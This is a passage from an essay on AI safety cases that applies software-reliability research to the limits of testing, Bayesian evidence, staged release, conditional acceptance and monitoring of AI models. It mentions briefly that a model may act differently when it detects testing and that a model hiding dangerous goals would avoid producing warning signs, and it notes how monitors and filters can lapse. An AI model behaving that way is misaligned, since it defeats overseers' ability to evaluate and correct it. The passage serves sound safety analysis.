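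Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion from standard methods of testing equipment. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure is over a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Extrapolating from one experimental program, they estimated that its programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to make it reliable enough, and that the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

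AI developers can test a model much faster by running many copies at once. If a million randomly chosen conversations contain no serious failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about three in a million. That still allows up to about 3,000 failures in a billion conversations, but the developer could perhaps test a billion.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, an article looking back on their earlier work, agree that faster computers have made far more testing possible. But they say other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test set-up is realistic and whether the program that marks the results is right. These doubts are serious for AI because attackers don't choose their questions at random, and a model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. Running more tests doesn't help with a fault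 they all share, just as adding reviewers doesn't help if they all have the same blind spot.

Littlewood and Strigini also complain that people wrongly cite their 1993 paper as setting fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. They meant that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Engineers can support much stronger claims about a nuclear protection system that has only a few lines of code than about an air traffic control network.

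Large AI models are near the unfavourable end of that range. Aircraft and reactor engineers get past the limits of testing by understanding how the system works inside. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby thought this was not feasible for machine learning, which left only a model's inputs and outputs to study. In their view, random testing, robustness checks and red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack the system, "deliver very low confidence".

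This is a good objection to any claim that a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. It also applies to the sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues, which limits the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to one in ten million. It is weaker against the chat assistant's top claim, because a test with a few dozen volunteers would probably reveal whether the model turned untrained people into competent attackers.

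### Combining evidence and starting small

One reply is that engineers don't have to rely on testing alone. Suppose they have examined a system's design and are 95% confident that it contains no dangerous faults. If it then runs for n hours without failing, the chance of another 10n hours without a failure is about 96%, even on the worst assumption about how often a faulty system would fail, compared with 9% from testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby use this kind of calculation, called conservative Bayesian inference, to explain how engineers can justify strong claims about aircraft with a practical amount of testing.

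But most of the 96% comes from the engineers' initial 95%. If they had been only 50% confident in the design, the same test would have given about 60%. Nobody can yet examine the inside of a large language model and be 95% confident that it has no dangerous faults, so the method helps aircraft engineers much more than AI developers. Littlewood and Strigini also found that combining different kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, but that these often still fall several orders of magnitude short of the requirement.

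Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore rely on the AI model as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems that can stop it. Engineers could verify a switch that takes the chat assistant offline. Recognising a dangerous answer is harder, so they would probably use another AI model for that, with weaknesses of its own.

A developer can also start with a small release. The billion hours in the aircraft example cover the whole life of the fleet. In the first year, with few copies in use, the board might need confidence in only 100,000 hours. If engineers were already 95% confident in the design, 10,000 hours of testing would justify the board's confidence, and ten copies could complete them in about six weeks. The first year's experience would then support the second year's use, and so on. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping, but it avoids the fault in Roxanne's reasoning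 about her fuel gauge, because the system could fail and prove the engineers wrong.

Koopman, whom Bloomfield and Rushby cite as a critic, objects to bootstrapping when tests and accumulated experience are the only grounds for it, but accepts it when there is good reason for confidence at the start. Early users still take a greater risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is ethical if the risk is tolerable from the start. Their answer is reasonable for people who choose to use the product, but if the chat assistant helped attackers, the first victims would be people whose computers were broken into, and they would not have agreed to the risk. AI developers also replace their models often, and the old model's record is only partial evidence about the new one.

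### The risk of the alternatives

Refusing to release a system can also do harm. Bloomfield and Rushby put the rate of fatal accidents on American roads at a little over 10 per billion miles. Suppose a self-driving car has a 90% chance of having a rate of 2 and a 10% chance of having a rate of 30. The expected rate is

0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8,

which is less than half the existing one. A regulator could reasonably allow a few of these cars on the road, despite a one-in-ten chance that they are about three times as dangerous as the cars they replace. The public might not agree. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, thought that even a tenfold cut in deaths would be nowhere near enough.

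The comparison is less helpful for dangers that hardly exist without the new system. If the developer never releases its model, nobody can use that model to start an epidemic. Releasing it adds less risk if a rival will soon release something just as dangerous, but every developer can make this argument, and by acting on it they could together cause the release that each said was inevitable.

Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 1993 that if nobody can show that a system meets a very strict requirement, one option is to openly set a less strict one, at least at first. The decision is then a social and political one about acceptable risk, and engineers don't have to stretch the evidence to fit. This is more honest, but it makes it harder to leave the decision to the developer, since most people who would bear the risk are outside the company.

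### Provisional acceptance

A board can accept a safety case for a limited time and on stated conditions. Offshore operators in Britain must thoroughly review theirs at least every five years, but five years is a long time in AI. In the sample case by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for some further training and for a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software connected to the model. Once improvements exceed this allowance, the developer must prepare a new safety case.

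For the chat assistant, the board could decide that its acceptance lapses if any of these happens:

- A year passes, or the developer changes the model.
- Someone finds a way to use the model to solve more than 12 of the 40 exercises of either kind.
- Monitoring stops for more than a day.
- Anyone discovers a route to the model that the safety case left out.

Conditions like these work only if someone would notice a breach. Suppose Anthropic had made its February assessment conditional on its biological-weapons filters staying on. The condition would have failed from the start, because the filters were off on its contractors' platforms. Logging was off there too, so no one would have noticed without testing the filters from a contractor's account.

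The board should also decide in advance what happens on the expiry date. If the assistant stays online until someone proves it is dangerous, the date has little effect. If it goes offline unless the board renews its acceptance, the developer has a reason to produce new evidence in time. But the developer also has a reason to press for a quick renewal, and the Nimrod case shows that reviewing an old system can become mere paperwork.

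Civil aviation combines approval before use with monitoring afterwards. Airlines report incidents, investigators look for the causes, and the FAA can order repairs or ground a fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying after someone finds a fault and the repairs are imperfect. But monitoring limits the damage only if people act on it quickly, and the FAA didn't ground the 737 MAX until after the second crash. AI developers may also struggle to act quickly, as the low confidence in Barrett and colleagues' seven-day example suggests.

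### Evidence gathered after release

Whether the board was justified in releasing the system depends on the evidence it had at the time, so a developer cannot cite a quiet year afterward as proof that the release was right. A drunk driver who gets home safely was still wrong to drive. Later evidence can justify keeping the system in use, and it can support the top claim, as months of public use did for METR.

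A *plan* to collect evidence is different, because the board can consider it before the release. The earlier safety case had a 7% chance of being flawed and a possible loss of 1,000 units, so the expected loss was 70 units. If the harm would build up gradually, and the developer could detect it and withdraw the system after a tenth of the harm had happened, the expected loss would fall to 7 units. If all the harm would happen at once, the expected loss would stay at 70 however good the monitoring was. The same safety case could therefore be good enough for a release with the first kind of danger but not for one with the second.

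A year without a catastrophe is also poor evidence about rare disasters. If a flawed system had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, it would have a 98% chance of getting through its first year without one. A board that initially put the chance that the safety case was flawed at 7% should still put it at about 6.9% after such a year.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend learning from failures where some failures are acceptable, but say this doesn't directly apply where harm would be existential or irreversible. In those cases, they suggest monitoring for early warnings and near misses. If blocked requests for help with attacks rose from ten a week to a thousand, the chat assistant's developer would have a warning before anyone succeeded. This works only for disasters with visible precursors, and a model hiding dangerous goals would try not to produce any.

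If a release could cause irreversible harm, the board needs sufficient evidence before the release. If nobody can provide that evidence, the safety case is not established for that decision, even if every further check would be a waste of money. The board can still approve a smaller, reversible release, such as the trial with fifty employees, provided it doesn't carry the same danger.
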